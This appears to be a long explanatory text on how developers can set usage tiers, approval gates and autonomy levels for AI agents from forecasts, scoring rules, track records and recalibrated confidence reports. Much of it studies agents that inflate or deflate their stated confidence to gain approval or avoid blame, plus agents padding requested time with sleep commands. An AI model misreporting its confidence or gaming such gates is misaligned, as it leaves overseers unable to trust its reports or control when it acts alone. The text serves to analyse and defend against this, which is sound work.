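A developer can structure an agent's usage limits like a seller's tariff. A free allowance lets the agent do ordinary tasks without interruption, and a steep charge or a stop beyond it forces a decision about unusual ones. The seller's method of setting the numbers is no use to the developer, because the seller earns money when customers unexpectedly exceed the allowance, while the developer pays for the extra compute. The allowance should therefore follow measured usage, with a warning before it runs out. A company that sells agent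 usage to subscribers has the same incentive as the seller, since subscribers may not foresee how much an agent will use.

### Agents' forecasts of their own token use

Like Grubb's customers, agents are too sure of their forecasts when they predict their token use. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' own 90% ranges for token use with those of a statistical model trained on earlier runs. A 90% range should contain the true figure nine times in ten. On 48 tasks that agents had run repeatedly, the ranges they gave before starting contained the total 53% of the time. The ranges they gave after each call to the model contained the remaining use 77% of the time. The statistical model reached 82% and 91%, though its ranges at the start were about twice as wide.

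Agents' forecasts of their token use are also too low on average. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In separate runs, each model inspected the repository and predicted its token use without attempting the fix. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated its use. The error was largest for input tokens, which pile up because the model rereads its growing history at every step. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much.

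Even a perfect forecaster would have to give a wide range for an agent's usage, because it varies so much between runs. On the same task, a model's most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others. Accuracy peaked at intermediate cost, and the most expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

Bai and colleagues also compared the 100 tasks that every model failed with the 230 that every model solved. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the failed tasks, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more. Harder tasks may need more tokens anyway, but Bai and colleagues think the models can't reliably tell when a task is beyond them, as in the stopping example.

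#### Stopping when the agent calls a task impossible

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models on a box-pushing puzzle, document search, SWE-bench and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run to the same model and asked it at every turn to give a range for the remaining budget or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the ranges were too low more often than too high. In runs that failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was used.

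Stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If half of the runs fail, and stopping saves half of their tokens but lowers the success rate by 3 points, stopping is worthwhile as long as a success is worth less than the tokens used in about eight failed runs. In the stopping example, where a success is worth 10 blocks and an overconfident agent wastes 8 on an impossible task, stopping would clearly be worthwhile. But the models were judging recordings, so answering "impossible" had no consequences for them. An agent whose run would end might answer differently.

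A separate forecaster avoids that problem. In a replay of 288 GPT-5.4 runs, Ouyang and colleagues found that stopping rules based on their statistical model used 21% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while letting the same share of runs reach their recorded end. The replay didn't measure how many of those runs solved the task. Before a run started, the model's forecasts were on average slightly worse than the best alternative's, but its forecasts after each call had 28% lower error.

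These results support starting an agent on a small tier, based on the token use of past successful runs, and reconsidering the tier during the work. An agent that chose its own tier at the start would often choose one that was too small.

### Agents' forecasts of their own running time

Agents tend to overestimate time, although they underestimate tokens. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate how long they would take on 68 short tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two smaller open models underestimated, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the real times. On six multi-step tasks, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. Garikaparthi's explanation is that models have learned how long tasks take people but can't observe their own speed, which depends on the hardware and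 software that run them.

The newer agents in *AgentTime* also overestimated their running time. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks, then did the tasks in separate runs with no time limit. All three had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median running times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes. Sol's forecasts were too high on 83% of the tasks, Astra's on 66% and Fable's on 63%. A tier based on these forecasts would usually allow too much time, so a developer needs a separate correction for each resource.

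The agents also differed in how closely they kept to the time they were given. When the prompt told them to work for a set period, Astra finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked 12 times as long and Fable less than twice as long.

Asking for more working time usually didn't improve the result. When the prompt asked for the longest time instead of the shortest, typically 16 times as long, scores rose on only about a quarter of the tasks and stayed the same on nearly two thirds. Some tasks did need more time. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

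Of the 158 Astra runs with usable transcripts, the agent used some of the extra time to recheck earlier work in 74. In 14, it ran a sleep command after it appeared to have finished. An instruction to work for longer may produce only waiting, so a developer who wants more checking should specify which checks to run.

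## Agents that overstate their confidence in order to be allowed to act

The agents discussed so far chose badly from menus and usage tiers because they misjudged their own reliability. An agent may also report more confidence than it has in order to pass a gate and act alone. Under the Brier score, an agent normally does best by reporting its true confidence. This can fail when the report also decides who does the work, either because that decision determines whether anyone scores the report or because the agent gains from the decision itself.

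### Scores that depend on the decision

Suppose a developer rewards an agent's forecasts with 1 minus the Brier penalty, but only on tasks the agent does alone, because nobody finds out how it would have done on the others. The agent may do a task alone only if it reports at least a 0.8 chance of success. If it believes its chance is 0.5 and says so, a person does the task and the agent gets no reward. If it reports 0.8 instead, it expects a penalty of 0.34 and so a reward of 0.66.

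If the score is just the penalty, without the added 1, the agent has a reason to understate its confidence instead. An agent that believes 0.85 expects to lose 0.1275 if it reports honestly and nothing if it reports 0.79, so it does better by reporting 0.79. Adding 1 to every score doesn't affect what an ordinary forecaster reports, but here it turns reports that are too low into reports that are too high.

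Researchers first encountered this problem in decision markets, where experts forecast the results of several options and an organisation takes the one with the best forecast. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The market pays experts only for improving on the previous forecast for the option the company takes.

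If the expert corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the expert, who has not improved the wind forecast, earns zero. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The expert has then knowingly led the company to the worse investment. Othman and Sandholm had noticed the problem in 2010 and showed that if a given forecast always leads to the same choice, no score gives a single expert a strict reason to be honest.

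#### Trying every option some of the time

Chen and colleagues solve this by giving every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecast, and dividing the score by that chance. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly only if any question might be graded and the questions less likely to be graded count for proportionally more.

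A developer could let agents that report a success probability of at least 0.8 work alone 95% of the time and all others 5% of the time, multiplying the score by 1/0.95 for the first group and by 20 for the second. The expected score for any report is then the same as if the developer had scored every task, so agents again do best by reporting truthfully. But in the worked example, an agent with a true success probability of 0.5 loses the developer 10 whenever it works alone, so the 5% chance means an average loss of 0.5 on each such task. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market always needs this randomness, and that exceptions are rare with a single expert.

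#### Asking for a recommendation

The developer could also ask which option is best and always follow the answer. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that a score can then give the agent a strict incentive to be honest only about the best option and its expected value. Rewarding any other kind of accuracy makes the agent favour options whose results are easy to predict. Under a Brier score, for example, a coding agent would expect a penalty of 0.16 for recommending an approach with an 80% chance of success and zero for recommending one that is sure to fail.

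The scoring rules that do work amount to selling the agent shares in the task's value. Suppose a share pays one point for each unit of value that the developer gets from the task, and the agent may buy up to ten, with the first priced at 0.5 points, the second at 1.5, the third at 2.5 and so on. An agent that thinks its probability of success is 0.9 expects level C to be worth 6, so it recommends C and buys six shares. The developer learns that the agent's estimate is between about 0.89 and 0.91. An agent that thinks the probability is 0.7 recommends level B, which it expects to be worth 1, and buys one share. When the only outcomes are success and failure, the developer can calculate the probability from the expected value, so it loses little by asking only for the expected value.

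Competition may also help. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that scoring several agents against each other, so that one's gain is another's loss, removes their incentive to steer the decision towards predictable options.

### An agent with a stake in acting alone

A developer who sends rejected work to a reviewer sees the result of every task and can score every report, but the agent may still gain from working alone. Boutilier (2012) found that human experts usually have an incentive to misreport when they have an interest in the decision their forecast will influence.

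Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, work this out for AI agents whose confidence decides whether they may act. The agent has a true success probability *p*, reports *r*, and receives

payoff = −*w* × (*r* − *p*)² + *s* × *G*(*r*)

Here *G*(*r*) is the chance that the gate approves an agent that reports *r*. The calibration weight, *w*, sets how heavily the agent is penalized for an inaccurate report, and the autonomy stake, *s*, is what the agent gains from approval. Lovén and colleagues write the stake as a weight multiplied by the task reward, since an agent whose action is blocked earns no reward. The developer scores the report on every task, whether or not the agent acts.

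With no stake, the best report is *p*. With a sharp gate at *g*, which approves every report of at least *g* and rejects the rest, an agent whose *p* is below *g* has two sensible options. It can report *p* and be rejected, for a payoff of zero, or report exactly *g* and receive *s* − *w*(*g* − *p*)². It inflates whenever

*s* / *w* > (*g* − *p*)²

The agent inflates its stated confidence if *p* is within √(*s*/*w*) of the gate. Because of the square root, even a small stake can lead agents to inflate. If the stake *s* is a hundredth of the calibration weight *w*, every agent within 10 points of the gate inflates. Cutting the stake to a quarter of that size only halves the distance, to 5 points.

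If approval becomes gradually more likely as the report rises, the agent inflates a little instead of jumping to the threshold. For small stakes, the best report is approximately

*r* = *p* + (*s* / 2*w*) × *G*′(*p*)

where *G*′(*p*) is how steeply the chance of approval rises at *p*. Suppose that *s*/*w* is 0.01. If the chance climbs from 0 to 1 between reports of 0.75 and 0.85, the slope is 10 and an agent in that range adds 5 points. If it climbs between 0.5 and 1, the slope is 2 and the agent adds 1 point. Reports are more honest under the gentler gate, but the developer makes worse use of them. An agent with *p* = 0.7 would work alone 42% of the time, when it should always have a review.

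### Where to put the gate

The developer knows that agents will inflate their reports and can raise the gate to compensate. In the worked example, level C is better than level B when *p* is above 0.8. If *s*/*w* is 0.01, agents will inflate their reports by up to 0.1, so the gate should be at 0.9.

| True *p* | Right level | Report with the gate at 0.8 | Level | Report with the gate at 0.9 | Level |
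|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | B | 0.65 | B | 0.65 | B |
| 0.75 | B | 0.80 | C | 0.75 | B |
| 0.85 | C | 0.85 | C | 0.90 | C |
| 0.95 | C | 0.95 | C | 0.95 | C |

With the gate at 0.9, an agent at 0.75 would have to overstate by 15 points, taking a penalty of 0.0225 to gain 0.01, so it reports truthfully and gets a review. An agent at 0.85 has to add only 5 points, so it reports 0.9 and is allowed to act. Every agent between 0.8 and 0.9 does the same, but the gate still admits exactly the agents the developer would have chosen. Lovén and colleagues compare the gate to the reserve price in an auction, which a seller sets above the naive cut-off because bidders act strategically. They prove that this sharp gate is optimal, and that a gate whose chance of approval rises in a straight line over the whole range is never optimal.

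The general rule is to set the threshold at the true cut-off plus √(*s*/*w*). Since no report can exceed 1, a cut-off of 0.8 can be raised by at most 0.2, so the rule works only while *s*/*w* is at most 0.04. Above that, no threshold sorts the agents correctly. If *s*/*w* is 0.09, an agent with *p* = 0.7 is just willing to report certainty, so every agent above 0.7 reports 1, and the best threshold is 1. If agents are spread evenly between 0.7 and 1, the developer loses 0.5 per task compared with perfect sorting. Approving some reports at random could recover part of this loss, but Lovén and colleagues leave the best way to do so as an open problem.

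The stake also has to be the same on every task. If *s*/*w* is 0.01 for routine tasks and 0.0225 for more rewarding ones, a gate at 0.9 lets routine tasks through when *p* is at least 0.8 and more rewarding ones when *p* is at least 0.75. If failures do the most damage on the more rewarding tasks, the gate accepts a lower *p* on the tasks that should require a higher one.

#### Inflation on top of a mistaken belief

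The gate at 0.9 also works only if the agent knows *p*. An agent that overestimates *p* by 0.15, like those in the corrected menu, believes *p* is 0.95 when it is actually 0.8. It is willing to overstate that belief by 0.1 to get approval, so the gate would have to be at 1.05.

A gate could correct for either error alone, but the two add up. If the agent honestly reported its mistaken belief, a gate at 0.95 would sort correctly, and if it inflated an accurate belief, a gate at 0.9 would. When both errors are present, a correct gate exists only if the true cut-off, the overestimate and √(*s*/*w*) add up to at most 1. With an overestimate of 0.15, *s*/*w* can be at most 0.0025, a quarter of the value in the example.

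Setting the gate at 1 does limited harm in this case. An agent reports 1 if it believes *p* is at least 0.9, which means the true *p* is at least 0.75, so the gate wrongly admits only agents between 0.75 and 0.8. The lower cut-off, between a person doing the task and a reviewed agent, is still enforceable, because an agent at that cut-off reports 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.85, which is below 1. But if agents overestimate themselves as much as they did on SWE-bench Pro, neither a gate nor the corrected menu can enforce the upper cut-off, even if the agents are candid.

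### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy together

The trilemma in the paper's title concerns three properties a developer might want in an agent. Full helpfulness means that the agent always picks the action with the highest task reward. Full calibration means that its report equals its true chance of success on every task, and full autonomy means that the gate approves everything it does. Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can have all three if the best action on some tasks has a chance of success below the threshold.

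The proof uses one of those tasks. A fully helpful agent picks the best action and, if it is also fully calibrated, reports that action's true chance of success. That chance is below the threshold, so the gate doesn't approve the action, and the agent isn't fully autonomous.

An agent can have any two of the three under a sharp gate. Consider a database migration that the agent has a 0.7 chance of getting right, with the gate at 0.8. It can:

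- report 0.7 and wait for a person, which gives up autonomy;
- report 0.8 and go ahead, which gives up calibration;
- make a smaller change that it is 95% sure of and report that honestly, which gives up helpfulness and is possible only if such a change exists.

This impossibility result is weaker than it sounds. A gate exists to stop some honest agents from acting alone, so the theorem follows almost directly from having one. Most developers would be happy with the first option, because an agent that asks for review at 0.7 is behaving as intended. The theorem also rules out only a perfect score on all three counts, and fewer agents inflate their reports as the stake shrinks relative to the calibration weight. The inflation formulas and the position of the best gate are more useful, because a developer can use them to predict how far the reports will drift and when a threshold can't make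 up for it.

#### Reports that look calibrated

The impossibility result does not hold under the usual definition of calibration, which compares reported confidence with success rates over groups of tasks and is weaker than the theorem's definition. Suppose an agent has a 0.95 chance of success on half of its tasks and a 0.7 chance on the other half. If it reports the average, 0.825, every time, its calibration error is zero, and a gate with a threshold of 0.8 lets it do every task, including those with a 0.7 chance of success.

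Lovén and colleagues raise this objection and answer that such reports carry no information about the task at hand, which the gate is meant to use. In the worked example, letting this agent work alone on everything is worth 3 per task, while assigning level C to the easy half and level B to the hard half would be worth 4.5. A developer who audits only calibration error could pass a gated agent that pools its reports in this way, so the audit should also measure whether the agent reports higher confidence on tasks that succeed.

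Agents that inflate their stated confidence to pass a threshold also damage the ranking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* recommends treating agents' stated confidence as a ranking signal and recalibrating it before reading it as a probability. But if agents must report 0.9 to be allowed to act, all those whose actual confidence is between 0.8 and 0.9 will report 0.9, and recalibration can't recover their order. A correction fitted when the reports had no consequences will also be wrong once they determine which agents may act.

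### What the agent has to know

The strongest assumption in the model is that the agent knows its true probability of success exactly while the developer doesn't know it at all. Lovén and colleagues describe this as a convenience. They claim only that training on such a payoff favours inflated reports, not that a language model computes *p* and then decides to exaggerate. The model also takes the agent's choice of action as fixed, so it excludes an agent that switches to an easier version of the task to get past the gate. It also requires the developer to announce the gate beforehand and stick to it.

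Current models fall well short of exact self-knowledge. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence expressing either confidence or doubt into a model's partly finished reasoning, then let the model answer the problem itself or hand it to a tool. In the median of 18 experiments with open-weight models, the models delegated 20.6 percentage points more often after doubt than after confidence. But whether a model changed its decision on a problem was only weakly related to whether it would have got that problem wrong unaided.

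If an agent like this inflates its reports, the developer loses little, because the reports contained little information to begin with. The theory matters more for agents that rank their own tasks well, such as the research agents whose final confidence had an AUROC of 0.85. Their reports are useful for a gate, so inflating them could do real harm.

### Evidence that a gate raises reports

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions by selecting among a model's answers, without training the model. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, 100 tasks with checkable answers: 40 arithmetic problems, 30 factual questions and 30 short programs. The model answered each task many times. They measured its confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the answer's tokens.

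A program then drew *N* answers and kept the one with the highest score, a method called Best-of-N selection. The score was the payoff formula above, with the Brier penalty calculated from whether the answer was correct. The 540 configurations combined six values of *N* from 1 to 32, six ratios of autonomy stake to calibration weight from 0 to 4, three gates (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) and five random seeds.

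With no stake in approval, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the Brier penalty compared with taking a single answer. With 32 answers, a ratio of 4 raised the penalty by 41% compared with no stake. On tasks where the model's true success rate was below the 0.7 gate, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. Inflation rose with the ratio and levelled off at about 1. These effects vanished when the program picked answers at random.

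One of the five confirmed predictions was that inflation would be concentrated on tasks below the threshold. But the pattern persisted under random selection, so it reflects the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard tasks and is not evidence for the effect of the gate.

In the full experiment, all five predictions had the same outcome for two more model families, Gemma 2 and Yi, though inflation rose less with the stake. Yi was a reserve that replaced Mistral, which produced too many answers that the software couldn't parse. Lovén and colleagues chose their tests before collecting data, later revised two of them to fit the theory better, and disclosed both versions.

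The results confirm that the highest-scoring answer under this payoff is often an inflated one. They don't show that any model learned to inflate, because the models' parameters never changed and a program with access to the correct answers selected the answers. The "reports" weren't statements by the models either. Lovén and colleagues did ask the model to state its confidence, but they dropped that measure because it was 1.0 for 93% of the selected answers and 0.95 for the rest.

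The stakes were also very large. The smallest nonzero ratio was 0.25, more than six times the limit above which no threshold can enforce a cut-off of 0.8. The experiment therefore didn't test the response that looks most practical, which is to raise the threshold slightly for agents with a small stake. The size of the ratio in deployed agents remains unknown.

More direct evidence comes from *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models a user who receives a confidence report for each request and either delegates the task or does it herself. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game, because an agent would gain by misreporting. The language model tested in the game severely inflated its confidence in nearly every situation. It also did so on real tasks, where the strategic incentives made its reports less accurate and less informative.

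The same work identifies a motive to under-report confidence. Unless the user delegates the task, she doesn't find out whether the agent would have succeeded, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence and being turned down. This is a version of the missing-score problem, with reputation in place of a Brier penalty. A developer who reviews rejected work removes the motive, because the developer sees the failure anyway.

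#### Inflation under gradient training

Lovén and colleagues also consider an agent whose reports vary around an average according to a bell curve, where training moves the average in small steps. If the average equals *p*, a small move in either direction barely changes the Brier penalty, because the penalty is flat at its lowest point. Moving the average up makes approval more likely, so the first step goes up, however small the stake.

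Where the average report settles depends on the stake. For an agent with *p* = 0.7, a sharp gate at 0.8 and reports that typically vary by 0.1 around their average, it would settle at about 0.71 with a ratio of 0.01 and about 0.78 with a ratio of 0.04.

Training can teach an agent to overstate its confidence only if its reports vary enough to sometimes pass the gate. An agent that always reports exactly 0.7 would gain nothing from trying 0.71, since the gate rejects that too and the penalty is higher. Small changes would leave it honest, even if jumping to 0.8 would increase its reward.

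The proof assumes that reports are spread symmetrically and without limit in both directions. Real reports lie between 0 and 1, and this restriction can reverse the result. Lovén and colleagues give an example in which reports follow a bell curve centred on 0.2 and cut off at 0 and 1, with a gate at 0.7. Training would push the reports down unless the stake was more than about 7.6 times the calibration weight, although an agent free to pick its best report would inflate it when the stake was only a quarter of the calibration weight. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect inflation in training when some reports already land near the gate, but it is a weaker guide when few do.

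### Charging for approval

The simplest remedy is to cancel the agent's gain from approval. Boutilier proposed a rule that compensates the expert for what it loses when the decision goes against its interest, so that the combined payment works like an ordinary scoring rule. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) show in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that a Brier score minus an approval charge equal to the agent's gain makes truthful reports optimal under any decision rule. The developer could then set the gate at 0.8 and use the reports without adjusting them.

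Without a penalty for overstating confidence, the only approval rules that keep reports truthful are those that give every report the same chance of approval, and these can't separate reliable agents from unreliable ones. However, a developer can make equally good decisions without the penalty by raising the threshold, since a threshold of 0.9 with inflated reports can admit the same agents as a threshold of 0.8 with a penalty. The penalty therefore matters mainly to a developer who also needs the reports for something else, such as deciding which work to review first.

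The charge for approval has to match the agent's stake in being approved. Suppose the agent gains 0.01 from approval, with a calibration weight of 1. If the developer charges 0.005, the agent still gains 0.005, so agents within 7 points below the gate will inflate their confidence, compared with 10 points without the charge. If the developer charges 0.015, agents up to 7 points above the gate will report just below it to avoid approval. Estimating a trained agent's stake that precisely would be hard, and the stake may differ from task to task.

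### Committed delegation rules

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies that don't let the agent decide whether it may act alone. In one, the developer specifies in advance which actions the agent may take alone in which situations. The agent acts alone only if the action is on the list and its chance of success meets the threshold. Otherwise it passes the task to a person or a stronger model. It always reports its confidence truthfully. The system loses no task value or calibration, and gives up autonomy only on the delegated tasks.

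This requires a delegate who does the task as well as it can be done, and a way to enforce the rule on the agent. Without enforcement, the agent still gains by overstating its confidence. Lovén and colleagues assume enforcement because it takes a long time to detect overstated confidence from outcomes.

The assumption is easier to meet for the rule's list of actions than for its confidence threshold. The sandboxes and permission modes of coding agents already enforce such lists, whatever the agent reports. The threshold still depends on the agent reporting its confidence truthfully, which is the original problem. A developer can rely on the list, but it doesn't distinguish an easy migration from a hard one.

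### A separate estimator

The other remedy is to have one component do the work and a second, which Lovén and colleagues call a critic, estimate the chance of success. The gate uses only the critic's estimate. The critic's reward is its Brier score alone, with nothing added when the gate approves an action, so it has no incentive to inflate its estimate.

Separating the roles removes √(*s*/*w*) from the gate's position. In the example with a mistaken belief, a critic that is also 15 points too optimistic would need a gate at 0.95 instead of 1.05, so the developer could enforce the cut-off again.

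However, the critic needs as much information about the task as the agent has. A critic with a good score can still gate tasks poorly, because small errors in its estimates affect the gate much more than the score. If success probabilities are spread evenly and the critic's estimates are typically off by 0.05, about 2 tasks in 100 will wrongly go ahead without review, while the Brier penalty rises by only 0.0025. With errors of 0.1, these figures rise to 4 in 100 and 0.01.

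In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the reviewers were separate runs with no stake in approval, but they still overestimated the finished patches by 34 to 55 points and ranked them only slightly better than chance. Removing the incentive to inflate confidence did not correct the mistaken belief that the patches worked. Letting reviewers run the code might help more, since the ones in this experiment could only read it.

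The developer also has to score the critic on the tasks it blocks. In this version of the model, blocked tasks disappear, so a critic penalised only on approved tasks would do best by blocking nearly everything, since giving a low number avoids the penalty. The developer could get the missing outcomes by sending blocked tasks to an agent that works under review. If reviewing all of them is too expensive, the developer can review a random share and give those scores proportionally more weight, as Chen and colleagues' teaching assistant does.

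## Setting levels from track records and tests

A developer can tell agents X and Y apart by their results, because X succeeds on 85% of its tasks and Y on 55%. No menu that rewards only success and failure can separate them. Suppose the developer gives each agent 20 tasks at level B. Agents that get at least 15 right move up to level C, and a person takes over the work of the others. X passes this trial 93% of the time and Y 6%.

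With equal numbers of X and Y, each later task is then worth about 1.6 on average, compared with 1 if every agent stays at level B and 2 if the developer knows which agent is which. The trial loses no value, since the developer would have used level B anyway.

### How many successes a record needs

Twenty tasks are enough here because X and Y are far apart and the developer knows that no other kinds of agent exist. Usually the developer knows neither of these things and can only test whether an agent's *p* is above the threshold for level C, which is 0.8 in the worked example. The standard method is to calculate how often an agent with a *p* of exactly 0.8 would produce a record at least as good as the observed one. If this would happen 5% of the time or less, the developer can conclude at 95% confidence that *p* is above 0.8.

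An agent with a success rate of 0.8 gets *n* tasks right in a row with probability 0.8ⁿ. That is 0.055 for 13 tasks and 0.044 for 14, so it takes 14 tasks without a failure to bring the probability below 0.05. If the developer tolerates one failure, the probability of at most one failure is 0.8ⁿ + *n* × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, which first drops below 0.05 at 22 tasks.

Higher thresholds need much longer records. If an unreviewed failure loses *L*, level C beats level B when the expected loss, *L*(1 − *p*), is less than the review cost of 6, so *p* must exceed 1 − 6/*L*.

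| Loss from an unreviewed failure | *p* must exceed | Tasks needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8 | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 120 | 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 600 | 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A clean record needs roughly 3/(1 − *p*) tasks, or about *L*/2. If a failure would do 20 times the damage, the record must be about 20 times as long.

These tests reject many good agents. An agent with *p* = 0.9 belongs at level C, but it gets 14 tasks right in a row only 23% of the time. A longer test that allows more failures rejects fewer good agents. With 82 tasks and up to ten failures allowed, an agent with *p* = 0.9 passes 81% of the time, and an agent with *p* = 0.8 still passes less than 5% of the time.

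*CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying control policies that a computer learned by trial and error, gives similar figures for showing with 90% confidence that a policy fails at most 5% of the time. This takes 45 runs with no failures, 132 with three or 1,202 with fifty. A policy that actually fails 2% of the time would pass the 45-run test 40% of the time and the 132-run test 73% of the time.

The arithmetic holds only if the developer fixes the test in advance and the tasks are independent. A developer who promotes an agent at its first streak of 14 successes will eventually promote weak agents too, since an agent with *p* = 0.7 reaches such a streak after about 490 tasks on average. If tasks come in batches of seven that succeed or fail together, 14 successes amount to only two observations, and an agent with *p* = 0.8 gets both batches right 64% of the time.

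The developer doesn't have to require 95% confidence. A developer who cares only about the average result needs the average *p*, given the record, to exceed 0.8. If every value of *p* is equally likely at the start, four successes in a row are enough, since they raise the average to 0.83. But that assumption starts the average at 0.5, which is too high for coding agents that solve a third of their tasks. The 95% standard is safer for a developer who doesn't know what to assume.

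### Rare failures and records that go stale

Suppose an unreviewed failure loses 600 and an agent succeeds 99.5% of the time. Level C is then the right level, worth 3 more per task than level B. But the agent has only a 22% chance of passing a test that requires 299 successes in a row. At ten tasks a day, the test also takes a month, during which a person reviews every task, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

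Developers can try to save time by testing parts of a task separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case where the developer wants to show that an agent can't do something, such as set up its own infrastructure. The developer splits the task into milestones, starts the agent at each one and lets it try a few times.

Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten test attempts at each. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows at 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that limit for only 10 attempts. An agent therefore needs a new assessment if it gets a larger usage tier or a way to save its work. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume,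 without testing it, that success rates are no higher in deployment than in the evaluation.

A record can also mislead when the tasks change. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and four fifths of its trial tasks were easy. Its trial success rate is 88%, so it gets level C. If people then trust it with more difficult work and half its tasks are hard, the rate falls to 77.5% and level C is wrong, even though the agent hasn't changed.

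Separate records for easy and hard tasks would solve this, but each class of task needs its own 14 successes. Ten classes need 140.

A track record is weaker evidence after an agent gets a new model, because the record describes a different agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) cautions that an observation that was valid when it was made does not automatically still apply. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends repeating tests over time, because reliability can decline unnoticed as conditions move away from those of the test.

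### Recalibrating an agent's reports

A track record gives one success rate for a whole class of tasks. A developer that has also recorded the agent's stated confidence on each task can treat tasks within the class differently. Recalibration replaces each stated confidence level with the agent's actual success rate on past tasks where it reported that level.

1. Collect reports and outcomes. The developer asks for a report on every task, with the same prompt and at the same point in the work, and records whether the task succeeded. The log has to include tasks that the agent wasn't allowed to do alone. Otherwise it covers only the work the agent was confident about.
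2. Fit a map from reports to success rates.
3. Apply the map to new reports, and choose each task's level from the corrected number.
4. Recheck the corrected numbers against results that played no part in the fitting.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes three maps for the second step. Histogram binning sorts the reports into groups of equal size and replaces each report with its group's success rate. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting staircase that never goes down. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

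logit(corrected report) = *a* × logit(report) + *b*

where logit(*r*) is the logarithm of the odds, *r*/(1 − *r*).

The following log of 200 tasks is invented, and uses the simplest map, the success rate for each report.

| Report | Tasks | Successes | Corrected report | Level from the raw report | Level from the corrected report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 68 | 0.85 | C | C |
| 0.85 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | C | B |
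| 0.70 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | B | A |

Platt scaling with *a* = 0.82 and *b* = −0.65 gives nearly the same corrections (0.85, 0.68 and 0.51). Choosing levels from the raw reports is worth 0.7 per task, compared with 1 for ignoring the reports and always using level B, and 1.9 for using the corrected reports. But the log is short, so the evidence for putting the top group at level C is weaker than the 95% standard. An agent whose success rate was exactly 0.8 would get 68 or more out of 80 about one time in six.

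The recheck matters because a flexible map can fit chance patterns in the log. For this reason, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fits Platt scaling on one half of the data and applies it to the other. *Beyond ECE* (2026) compared maps on 15 datasets, using a standard method for predicting from tabular data. By its measure of risky confidence, the uncorrected scores were risky on 6 datasets, compared with 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression lowered the average calibration error but sometimes gave wrong predictions high confidence. These are the worst errors if high confidence earns level C.

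#### What the map can't add

A non-decreasing map can give neighbouring confidence reports the same value but cannot reverse their order, so GPT's reports on SWE-bench Pro were still little use for choosing between tasks after Platt scaling. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* also found that calibration error fell after recalibration while the ranking barely changed. Better-calibrated models may not be much better at ranking tasks either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that calibration had improved noticeably across model generations but discrimination had improved little.

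When confidence ranks answers well, correcting it takes little effort and is worthwhile. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) fitted correction maps to 23,391 candidate answers to maths problems from the open-weight model gpt-oss. After isotonic regression, 14% of the answers had a corrected confidence of 0.7 or more, and 91% of those were right. In the worked example, tasks like these would be worth 6.4 each at level C.

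Before correction, the calibration error rose from 0.10 on the easiest problems to between 0.31 and 0.41 on the five hardest of the ten difficulty tiers. A single correction map for all difficulties would correct the easy problems too much and the hard ones too little.

#### When the agent gains from the report

The map describes how the agent reported when the log was collected. Suppose the agent in the example prefers to act alone and learns that a report of 0.95 leads to level C. It then reports 0.95 on the 60 tasks where it used to report 0.85. The map still turns 0.95 into 0.85, so all 140 tasks go to level C and the average value per task drops from 1.9 to 1.0.

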